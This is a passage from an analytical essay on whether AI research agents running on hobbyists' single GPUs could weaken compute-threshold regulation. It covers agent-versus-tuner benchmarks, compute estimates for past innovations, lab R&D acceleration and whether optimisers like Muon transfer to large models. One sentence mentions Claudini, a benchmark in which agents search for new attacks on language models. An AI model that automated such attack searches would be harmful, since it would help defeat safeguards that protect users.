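Critics objected that Karpathy had rediscovered automated machine learning, or AutoML, which Google, Microsoft and others have used for years. AutoML software also runs many experiments and keeps the best model. It usually uses a statistical rule or random variation to pick each experiment from a list of options that a person has drawn up.

Karpathy replied that the older searches for architectures were "totally useless by comparison", according to Kahn, because a language model can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online. On Hacker News, Karpathy called the objection "wrong and short-sighted" but conceded that, without more specific instructions, the agent tends to do something like ordinary tuning. When Karpathy told it to take ideas from another project, it wrote new architecture code, some of which helped, and that round cut the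 GPT-2 record from 1.80 hours to 1.65. One user answered that a standard tuner would have found most of the agent's changes much faster. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), an analysis of 10,000 experiments, supports Karpathy's view in its title.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares conventional tuners with coding agents on Karpathy's task. The researchers gave each method 24 hours of five-minute runs on an H200, a data-centre chip, and repeated the whole search three times. The conventional tuners could adjust 14 settings within ranges that the researchers chose, while the coding agents could rewrite the training file. All the methods started from a score of about 0.991.

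| Search method | What it could change | Best score, average of three searches | Spread between searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| TPE, a conventional tuner | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any training code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any training code | 0.9826 | 0.0004 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, open-weight | Any training code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
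| Qwen3.5-0.8B, open-weight | Any training code | 0.9910 | 0.0001 |
| Tuner with Qwen3.5-0.8B | 14 settings | 0.9766 | 0.0008 |
| Tuner with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

TPE, a conventional tuner from 2011, compares the settings of good and bad runs and proposes settings more like the good ones. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even the best agent falls short of it, but the gap of 0.0002 is only about a tenth of the spread between searches, so the two are effectively tied. The combined method did best. It uses a different conventional tuner to propose settings, and on about 30 per cent of runs a language model receives the proposals and may replace them.

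So the critics are right about this task. But the models in the experiment had no internet access and could not search for papers, which are two of the advantages Karpathy claims for agents. A tuner also needs a person to specify which settings matter, and it cannot add a component that isn't on the list.

The tie matters for governance because it makes the first premise less novel. If a tuner from 2011 can find the same gains on one chip, hobbyists could have found them long before March 2026 without an AI agent. Agents could add new methods, but the evidence on those comes from other tests.

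### Can agents find new methods?

Much of that evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed validation loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned its early records into 19 tasks. In each, an agent receives the code behind one record and tries to match the next. Its score is the fraction of the human speed-up that it recovers:

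fraction recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If humans had cut a run from ten minutes to eight and the agent cut it to nine, the agent would score 0.5. Some agents received hints, ranging from an outline of the new code to a short paper explaining the idea. The models were from early 2025 and included DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They struggled to reproduce the known improvements even with detailed hints.

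Within a year, agents were helping to set new records in the same contest. METR (2026), a research group that measures what AI systems can do, examined all 77 records up to March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. Four recent records are each credited to an AI agent and a human. One of those agents noticed that one of the program's settings had no effect, a mistake that human contributors had missed for months.

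METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, and none introduced a new idea. But METR found them similar to recent human entries, and four cases are too few to show a difference, so the ratings don't show that agents can make only minor improvements. Shallow and moderate changes also matter, because together they account for a speed-up of about 21-fold. METR could not tell how much humans had guided the agents, how many attempts had failed, or how much compute the agents had used. All four contributions came from specialised systems that companies or research teams had built, so they are not evidence of what a hobbyist's coding assistant can do.

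Later systems give the agent more time and more freedom. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes one that searches the literature, designs experiments and runs them for 12 to 48 hours on four H100s, spending $150 to $200 on calls to GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. On a task that allowed 20 minutes of training, it reached a validation loss 22 per cent lower than the same language model reached in a single attempt. A single attempt is a weak baseline, so the result mostly shows that repeated experiments help and gives little indication of whether the agent found anything that experts did not know.

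Researchers have also applied the loop beyond pre-training. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists PostTrainBench, which covers post-training, InferenceBench, which covers running finished models, and Claudini, in which agents look for new ways to attack language models. Such attacks bear more directly on safety than a faster GPT-2 does, and compute thresholds don't cover the search for them because it doesn't require training a large model.

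### Who supplies the agent

The training in autoresearch happens on the user's machine, but the agent usually runs in a data centre belonging to Anthropic, OpenAI or another provider. In every cycle the user's computer sends the provider the training code and the latest results, so the provider can see the research, refuse to help with it or close the account. The service is also cheap. SkyPilot paid $9 for the Claude calls for its 910 experiments and $300 for the GPUs.

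This gives a government a possible point of control that doesn't depend on counting FLOP, though not a very good one. A request to adjust the learning rate of a tiny language model looks the same whether it comes from a student or from someone who plans to use the result in an illegal training run. A provider that refused such requests would mostly turn away students and engineers.

Users can also run the agent without a provider. In the test by Ferreira and colleagues, the open-weight Qwen3.5-27B ran on the same chip as the training and achieved about two-thirds as much improvement as Claude Opus 4.6. It did about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, a hosted model. The chip had 141 GB of memory, far more than a gaming card. But a model of this size takes up only about 13.5 GB, plus some working space, when its parameters are compressed to four bits each. It can therefore share an RTX 5090 with a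 small training run, or run on a second card. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, has since written about running Qwen 3.8 27B, a newer model of the same size, on a laptop.

Tuning alone does not require a strong language model. The small Qwen3.5-0.8B achieved nothing when it had to rewrite the code by itself, but with a conventional tuner it matched Claude Opus 4.6 working alone. TPE, a tuning algorithm, did as well without a language model. Stronger models matter more when the agent has to write working code. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap hosted model, failed to produce valid training code in about nine attempts out of ten, while only 5 per cent of Claude Opus 4.6's attempts ran out of memory. A hobbyist who wants new architectures therefore has more reason to depend on a provider than one who wants better settings, but Qwen3.5-27B could already do some of the work on architectures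 locally in March 2026.

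## How much computing a useful discovery takes

Agents on home computers have mostly found better settings for a particular machine. A frontier developer would want something more general, such as a new architecture or a better rule for adjusting parameters. Barnett estimated how much computation such discoveries have taken from 36 methods used in two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

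### Thirty-six innovations

Barnett chose these models because they were among the best open models when they came out and their developers described the training in detail. The catalogue covers only pre-training methods that the developers used. For each method, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total compute for all the models its inventors trained. Barnett also recorded the total speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips for a short time.

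Developing the Transformer took 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight GPUs, including the trial versions in which its inventors changed one part at a time to see what mattered. The European threshold is 250,000 times higher.

Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation. Most of these rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so their inventors only had to run a few steps and measure the time or memory saved, rather than train a model to show that it still learned properly. But most of the nine still called for more hardware than a hobbyist has. Researchers tested seven of them on hardware equal to between 5 and 480 H100s, mostly because the methods divide a model among many chips.

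Barnett asked how many of the 36 would have been possible if governments had capped the computing used in research. A cap at the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019, would have ruled out only about half, as would a limit of eight H100 chips. These figures overstate the effect of a cap, because researchers with fewer chips could run them for longer or design experiments that need less computing. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which already have enough chips for this kind of research.

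This counts against the idea that restricting researchers' access to compute would protect compute thresholds. It is weaker evidence for the claim about hobbyists, because eight H100s have the arithmetic speed of about 19 RTX 5090s.

### The same experiments on one gaming card

On Clark's assumptions, an H100 performs about 7.9 × 10^14 useful operations a second. An RTX 5090 is 0.42 times as fast, so it performs about 3.4 × 10^14 a second, or 2.9 × 10^19 a day. At that rate, the Transformer's 4 × 10^19 FLOP would take 1.4 days. The table shows times for other entries in Barnett's catalogue, calculated the same way.

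| Innovation | What it does | FLOP in the original experiments | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2015) | Splits text into fragments | 9.0 × 10^18 | 7 hours |
| AdamW (2017) | Adjusts the parameters | 1.8 × 10^19 | 15 hours |
| Transformer (2017) | Basic architecture | 4.0 × 10^19 | 1.4 days |
| Rotary position embedding (2021) | Tracks the order of the fragments | 9.6 × 10^19 | 3 days |
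| SwiGLU (2020) | Improves a component of each layer | 5.6 × 10^20 | 19 days |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Reduces memory traffic | 6.2 × 10^20 | 21 days |
| Auxiliary-loss-free load balancing (2024) | Spreads work among parts of a model | 2.8 × 10^21 | 3 months |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Balances model size against amount of text | 1.05 × 10^23 | 10 years |
| DeepSeekMoE (2024) | Uses only part of the model for each fragment | 1.2 × 10^23 | 11 years |
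| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | Compresses the model's record of earlier text | 1.6 × 10^23 | 15 years |
| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains the model to predict several fragments at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | 36 years |

These times assume 8-bit numbers. They double with 16-bit numbers, which many researchers use for training, because the card runs at half the speed. Some of the larger models also would not fit in the card's memory.

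In a month, one card could do the arithmetic for eight of the 27 innovations that needed a significant amount of computation. In a year it could do 16, but two of these are methods for splitting work among many chips, which nobody can properly test on one. So a patient hobbyist had enough computing power for many of the innovations behind modern language models, including their basic architecture.

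The dates are less encouraging for hobbyists. The most recent of the eight is FlashAttention, from May 2022. Another eight innovations in the catalogue date from 2024. Seven of them would each take more than six years on the card, and the other, the load-balancing method, would take three months.

### Rising costs

Barnett found that, among innovations that needed significant computation, the FLOP used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while hardware speed grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year. Computation got cheaper much more slowly than hardware got faster, so researchers were also spending more on each discovery.

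If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation of this type will use 10^24 FLOP, and the median project will have about 1,000 H100s. The projection is very uncertain, since Barnett's 95 per cent interval for the growth in FLOP runs from 1.9-fold to 3.4-fold a year, which gives between 12-fold and about 130-fold growth over four years.

A bigger problem is that the trend measures the compute researchers used, which may be far more than they needed. A team with a thousand chips will use them, if only to convince colleagues that a method works. The trend may mean that discoveries requiring little compute are running out, in which case a single card will soon be useless for this research. It may also mean only that researchers use whatever compute they have, in which case a hobbyist could still find something important at small scale. The catalogue doesn't show which explanation is right,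 though the load-balancing method and Muon, which came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, suggest that discoveries requiring little compute have not stopped.

### What published experiments leave out

The estimates cover only the experiments that researchers reported. They exclude failed attempts, the earlier work on which a paper builds, and later tests of whether a method still works in a much larger model. They also exclude methods that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret, and everything in post-training. Barnett suspects that post-training discoveries may have needed less compute because post-training itself used less, but this may change as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

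Company accounts give some idea of how much computing goes into work the public never sees. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026, for Epoch AI) compares three developers' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released.

| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
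|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, models that were never released and other research. The figures for the two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, come from their stock-market filings. OpenAI's figures are rougher because Epoch AI took the company's total spending from press reports and had to guess over how many years OpenAI had spread its research costs. These are all shares of spending. Experiments account for a smaller share of the FLOP, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

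Nobody knows whether the inventors in Barnett's catalogue had a similar ratio of unpublished to published work. If the Transformer's inventors used ten times the compute they reported, the whole project would still take two weeks on an RTX 5090. The same adjustment would raise multi-head latent attention from 15 years to 150. Unreported compute therefore matters most for the recent discoveries that were already out of a hobbyist's reach.

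The spending figures also show the value of knowing in advance what works. A company that learns this from a competitor could skip many experiments and spend more of its money on training. MiniMax's higher share of spending on training fits that explanation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a conclusion.

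### Can more thinking replace experiments?

AI agents give a hobbyist a lot of cheap research labour but no additional chips. How much this helps depends on whether labour can replace experiments. Better researchers may choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones. But if every good idea eventually needs a test that takes a lot of compute, extra ideas will only add to those waiting to be tested. Economists study this mainly to predict whether AI could rapidly improve itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, alongside human labour, data and training compute.

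Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics. Research effort F depends on research compute K and labour L:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. Suppose the weights are equal and a researcher gets ten times as much labour with the same compute. Research effort then rises 4.6-fold if σ is 2.58 and 3.2-fold if σ is 1. As σ approaches zero, the gain from the extra labour shrinks to nothing.

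Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A larger shift towards compute in response implies that labour and compute can replace each other more easily. The estimate was 2.58, so the two looked like good substitutes.

They then tried a model in which progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The cost of such an experiment rises as the largest models grow, even though each operation gets cheaper. In this model, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers does not speed up progress unless the company also runs more large experiments.

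Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Any other constant ratio would give the same estimates, but they could be far off if the ratio varied over time. The second model has a worse problem, because it uses training compute both to calculate the outcome and to explain it, which could produce a close fit regardless of how research works. Whitfill and Wu warn that its estimate "could be badly wrong".

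The economics therefore leaves the dispute open, but it shows that a hobbyist needs small experiments to be informative. If they are informative enough, an agent that designs them well can partly make up for having only one graphics card. If the decisive tests have to be large, the agent will produce promising ideas that only an organisation with a cluster can check.

### The laboratories have agents too

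Premise 4 is that hobbyists find something the laboratories would not have supplied anyway. The difference in scale makes this hard to believe. OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Anthropic probably had more than a million. If OpenAI used only a tenth of its chips for experiments, those chips would match about 400,000 RTX 5090s.

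Automation has also sped up the laboratories' own research. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

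The estimate depends on how METR analyses the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that different choices give 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and that including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. But even by the lower figures, the laboratories are improving at least as fast as before, and they have far more compute than any hobbyist.

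A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour, and Cotra (2026) works through the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on the accumulated compute multipliers from better methods. If training compute is not growing any faster, the multipliers must be growing two to three times as fast.
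2. Finding multipliers takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on its old path, labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, or roughly four to nine times.
3. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the current increase may need to be about tenfold.

Anthropic staff informally report about a twelvefold increase, which is close to Cotra's figure, although people are often poor judges of their own productivity.

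Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less of the acceleration than METR estimates. In Tadepalli's main model, research progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. If it increases both inputs in the same proportion, labour accounts for only 55 per cent of the gain, and AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80 per cent to 44 per cent. Tadepalli infers the extra compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. If the argument is right, cheap AI labour makes chips more valuable, and limits on R&D compute would slow a laboratory more than METR's attribution suggests.

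AI agents can make hobbyists much more productive while leaving them further behind laboratories. If labour and compute are equally important, as in Cotra's calculation, a tenfold increase in labour on one graphics card multiplies research output by about 3.2, the square root of ten. A laboratory gets the same benefit from its agents and can also add chips. OpenAI's total compute has grown about fourfold a year. If its experiment compute grows at that rate, its research output doubles each year relative to that of a hobbyist who keeps the same card.

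Laboratories also have stronger agents, because they use models before releasing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their models with "like 10,000x more compute" than the public does. That figure is a rough impression rather than a measurement, but a gap close to that size would outweigh most advantages a hobbyist might have.

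### What hobbyists might still add

A large number of hobbyists doesn't fully compensate for this, because they will often make the same discovery. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this duplication in its model of research, in which doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress. Duplication is probably severe among people who run the same program with the same few language models. Laboratories use related models and read the same papers, so their agents are likely to try many of the same changes.

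Barnett's catalogue gives a rough idea of who makes useful discoveries. It attributes 29 of the 36 innovations to industry, seven to universities and none to hobbyists. Universities produced four of the eight innovations that would take less than a month on an RTX 5090, but only three of the other 28. Researchers with few chips have therefore contributed a good deal to work that needs little computing. The catalogue probably understates contributions from outsiders, because developers tend to cite their own organisation's work. It also ends in 2024, before hobbyists had capable research agents.

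Hobbyists may also work on methods that laboratories neglect. Barnett suggests that researchers short of compute would develop methods that take little compute to test and are especially useful for models that take little compute to train. A laboratory planning a run of 10^26 FLOP has little reason to spend months improving training on a graphics card with 32 GB of memory. Such methods could help people below a compute threshold without helping the leading developers much. But to matter for governance, they would have to work in runs far larger than a single card can handle, large enough to produce a dangerous model.

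Speed and secrecy affect premise 4 in opposite directions. If compute multipliers now accumulate twice as fast as they did, the gain Karpathy's agent found equals less than three weeks of progress rather than five. A laboratory that doesn't have a hobbyist's trick will soon find an equivalent gain.

But laboratories don't publish everything they find. Anthropic explained its redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." A hobbyist who publishes a method that Anthropic already uses could save a small firm months of waiting. Premise 4 is therefore weak for frontier developers but more plausible for everyone else.

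Outsiders cannot judge how often this happens, because they would need to compare public discoveries with the laboratories' secret ones. Anthropic has proposed some disclosure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including how much of its research AI performs and how it allocates compute. Those figures would show how much effort a laboratory puts into research, but not whether it has already made a discovery that a hobbyist is about to publish.

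## Whether improvements found on small models hold on large ones

A five-minute training run on an RTX 5090 uses about 10^17 FLOP, and a run at California's threshold uses a billion times as much. Premise 2 is that a method that helps in the small run also helps in the large one. Developers can't afford to test every promising idea at full size, so they try a method at several smaller sizes and estimate how its benefit will change as size increases.

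### Gains that grow and gains that shrink

The scaling law introduced earlier is one case of a general formula:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

In the earlier version, E was 1.7, A was 1070, and α was 0.155. E is the part of the loss that training cannot remove, A sets the height of the curve, and α sets how steeply the rest of the loss falls as compute grows.

A method with a fixed compute multiplier lowers A but leaves α alone, so it saves the same proportion of compute in every run. A method that changes α has a multiplier that depends on the size of the run. Suppose the old method has the exponent α₁, the new one has α₂, and E is the same for both. Setting the two losses equal and solving for compute gives:

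g(C) = g₀ × (C/C₀)^δ, where δ = 1 − α₁/α₂

Here g(C) is the new method's multiplier when the old method would use compute C, and g₀ is the multiplier measured in a small run of size C₀. The table shows three hypothetical methods from C₀ = 10^17 FLOP up to the American thresholds.

| Training compute with the old method (FLOP) | Constant gain (g₀ = 1.3, δ = 0) | Shrinking gain (g₀ = 1.3, δ = −0.03) | Growing gain (g₀ = 1, δ = 0.1) |
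|---|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.3 | 1.06 | 2.0 |
| 10^23 | 1.3 | 0.86 | 4.0 |
| 10^26 | 1.3 | 0.70 | 7.9 |

The method whose gain shrinks with scale loses its advantage at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, and at 10^26 FLOP it would need 1.4 times as much compute as the old method. The method whose gain grows with scale gives no improvement on a home computer but cuts the compute for a frontier run almost eightfold. An automated research loop that compares scores at 10^17 FLOP would therefore choose the first method over the second.

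Very small changes in the curve can produce these results. If α starts at 0.155, raising it to 0.172 produces the growing gain, and lowering it to 0.150 produces the shrinking one. A careful hobbyist could repeat a test at 10^18 FLOP in about 50 minutes on the card, and at 10^19 FLOP in about eight hours. The shrinking gain would fall from 1.3 to 1.21 and then to 1.13. Random variation between runs makes that trend hard to see, though enough repeats would reveal it.

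### Where past improvements came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which kind of gain has mattered most. They started from Ho and colleagues' estimate that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

The first experiments removed or replaced one component of a small modern Transformer at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same validation loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes combined, including the switch from the LSTM, the standard architecture before the Transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text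 and models that use only some of their parameters at a time raised the total to about 76, which left a factor of roughly 290 still to explain.

They then trained both architectures at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for the Transformer and 20.5 million for the LSTM. The Transformer's loss fell faster as compute grew, with an α of 0.093 against the LSTM's 0.067. The formula above gives a δ of about 0.28, so the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The extrapolated advantage of switching to an early Transformer recipe is 352-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

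The other gain that grew with scale came from the Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022, which corrected how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. According to the paper's formula, the correction made almost no difference at 10^19 FLOP, which is about a day's work for one gaming card, so a researcher testing it at that scale would have had little reason to adopt it. It was equivalent to having 1.2 times as much compute at 10^20 FLOP and 3.7 times as much at 1.3 × 10^22.

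Gundlach and colleagues account for a 3,360-fold gain in total at the 2023 budget. The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up 88 per cent of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the decade may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they attribute to hardware. Methods for small models therefore improved far more slowly than the headline estimate implied, which weakens the case that home training will soon catch up with today's frontier.

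The totals are rough, because they extend trends from tiny models across several orders of magnitude. Raising or lowering the gap between the two exponents by a quarter gives totals ranging from 485 to nearly 36,000, even if the curves stay fixed at 10^16 FLOP. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The general pattern is more certain than the totals, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the Transformer's growing advantage directly, from 7.9 times at an easy target to 29 times at a harder one.

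Two of the study's results are less discouraging for hobbyists. When the researchers reversed four standard improvements made since 2017, α barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.089. Ordinary improvements to a Transformer, the sort an agent at home is likely to make, may therefore keep most of their value in large models, though that value is small. The Transformer was also far better than the LSTM even at the smallest sizes, so a search on small models would have found it.

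Researchers usually drop methods that do badly in small tests, so nobody knows how many of them would have been excellent in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out that limits on compute could therefore prevent people from discovering improvements as well as from using them.

### Optimisers that lose their advantage

An optimiser is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. AdamW has long been the standard, and many papers have claimed that a replacement trains models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested AdamW against ten rivals on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

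Tuning each optimiser separately removed much of the claimed advantage over AdamW. Several earlier papers had compared their optimiser with AdamW using settings copied from GPT-3. Changing only the learning rate in those settings made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. No other optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a properly tuned AdamW.

The best rival optimisers' advantage over AdamW also shrank as models grew, from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion, where they no longer improved the average score on standard tests. If the amount of text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows roughly with the square of model size, so this decline corresponds to a δ of about −0.05, somewhat worse than the shrinking gain in the table. Wen and colleagues fitted curves to their results and predicted that Muon, the best optimiser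 for small models on ordinary amounts of text, would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

Longer training can also change how optimisers rank. Muon fell behind two others when models trained on eight or more times the usual amount of text. Loss curves sometimes crossed several times near the end of a run as the learning rate fell.

Home agents have mostly found better settings, which probably also help less as models get larger. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, trained models with randomly chosen settings and found that 7.9 per cent of those with 4 million parameters came close to the best result, compared with 28.1 per cent of those with 134 million. More settings work well on a large model, so its developer has less to gain from an overnight search for the best learning rate.

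### Muon, from a contest to Kimi K2

Muon is also the best evidence that a discovery on small models can matter at the frontier. Keller Jordan and colleagues developed it in 2024 in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest whose model has 124 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2. According to the software's page, *Muon optimizer*, Muon improved the speed record by a factor of 1.35.

AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, whereas Muon adjusts a whole matrix of parameters at once. A correction to a matrix is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the others. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal, so the model doesn't learn mainly along those few directions. It replaces the correction M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strength of each direction, with approximately UVᵀ.

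The original version did not scale well. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, found that its advantage shrank when they trained a larger model on more text. Most of them work at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. They made three changes:

- They added weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Without it, some parameters grew so large that the chips could no longer store them precisely.
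- They corrected the size of the adjustments. The original rule made them too small for large matrices and too large for small ones, so Moonshot multiplied each adjustment by the square root of the matrix's longer side.
- They rewrote the software for clusters. Muon needs a complete matrix to calculate an adjustment, but training software spreads each matrix over many chips.

With these changes, Muon needed about 52 per cent of AdamW's compute to reach the same loss in tests on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Moonshot then trained a larger model, Moonlight, with Muon and an otherwise identical model with AdamW, and compared the two after 1.2 trillion tokens of text. The Muon version scored higher on a programming test (37.2 against 29.3) and a mathematics test (19.8 against 16.1). The two were almost equal on a test of general knowledge, and the AdamW version did better on one reasoning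 test.

A further problem appeared only in a larger model. Moonshot's report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a trial of a model with 53 billion parameters. Some of the numbers that control how much attention the model pays to each earlier fragment of text rose above 1,000, and values that high often make training unstable. Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, checks these numbers each time the parameters are adjusted. If the largest number in a part of the model exceeds 100, it scales down the parameters that produced it. With QK-Clip, Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has just over a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion fragments without any sudden jumps in loss.

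The table shows how the training runs grew. It uses the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter for each token of text, and the same assumptions about chip speed as before. The first figure is an upper limit based on the contest's slowest record, 45 minutes.

| Stage | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | 124 million | Below 2 × 10^19 | Under 15 hours |
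| Moonshot's largest scaling test | 1.5 billion | 3.5 × 10^20 | 12 days |
| Moonlight | 2.2 billion | 7.7 × 10^22 | 7 years |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 3 × 10^24 | 280 years |

A patient hobbyist could in principle have discovered the need for weight decay. Moonshot demonstrated it in a test on a model with about 800 million parameters, using roughly 5 × 10^20 FLOP, which would take 17 days on the card. The hobbyist could not have discovered the need for QK-Clip, because the trial model's parameters alone would not have fit in the card's memory, and the problem it fixes had not forced Moonshot to intervene in smaller runs.

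Moonshot also had some luck. *Dion3* (2026), which proposes a more efficient method of the same type, notes that the cluster software of the time happened to store parameters in a way that suited Muon, and that later versions stopped doing so. Kimi K2 also consists mostly of small matrices, which keep Muon's extra calculations manageable, and Moonshot divided the model among its chips in a way that spread those calculations out.

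### How much Muon still helps

Moonshot's result and the forecast by Wen and colleagues seem to contradict each other. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) attributes much of the disagreement to the choice of learning rate and weight decay, which its experiments show must be adjusted correctly as a model gets wider and deeper. Developers who get this wrong lose much of the benefit of Muon and similar optimisers in larger models, and could conclude that the methods no longer work.

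Later tests on larger models also count against the forecast. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, in training runs of about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Muon consistently matched or beat AdamW. Its advantage grew when the models processed more text between weight updates, which helps developers who want to use many chips at once. But the comparison with Wen and colleagues' results isn't exact, because these models have a different design and use only 3 billion and 8 billion of their parameters for each token.

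Muon therefore works in large models, but its gain there may be well below the twofold saving that Moonshot measured in small ones. The exponents in Moonshot's fitted curves were 0.052 for Muon and 0.054 for AdamW, which gives a δ of about −0.04. If that trend continued, the multiplier would fall from 1.9 to about 1.4 by the size of Kimi K2. This estimate is only a guess, because five small models cannot fix the exponents precisely and Moonshot did not train a second Kimi K2 with AdamW for comparison.

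The exact size of Muon's compute multiplier matters less for compute thresholds than one might expect. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold of 10^25. Without Muon, the model would have needed about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the multiplier is 1.1 and 5.8 × 10^24 if it is 1.9. Muon, the most successful optimiser to come out of a public contest, gave Moonshot a better or cheaper model, but the model would have stayed below the threshold without it.

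Muon is also only one of the contest's 77 records, and an early one. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, which describes the improvements made in mid-2025, warns that "not everything will generalize to larger scales." Other developers have adopted Muon, including the maker of GLM-4.5. But companies often don't disclose which tricks they borrow, so no one can calculate what share of the other records' improvements work on large models.

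### Do agents' discoveries transfer?

Karpathy's agent found its 20 improvements on a 12-layer model. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the improvements also worked together on a 24-layer model, producing the 1.80-hour record described earlier. Nanochat makes layers wider as it adds more of them, so the second model was several times larger. The result supports premise 2, but only for a modest increase in size. The 1.80-hour run used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, far below the European threshold.

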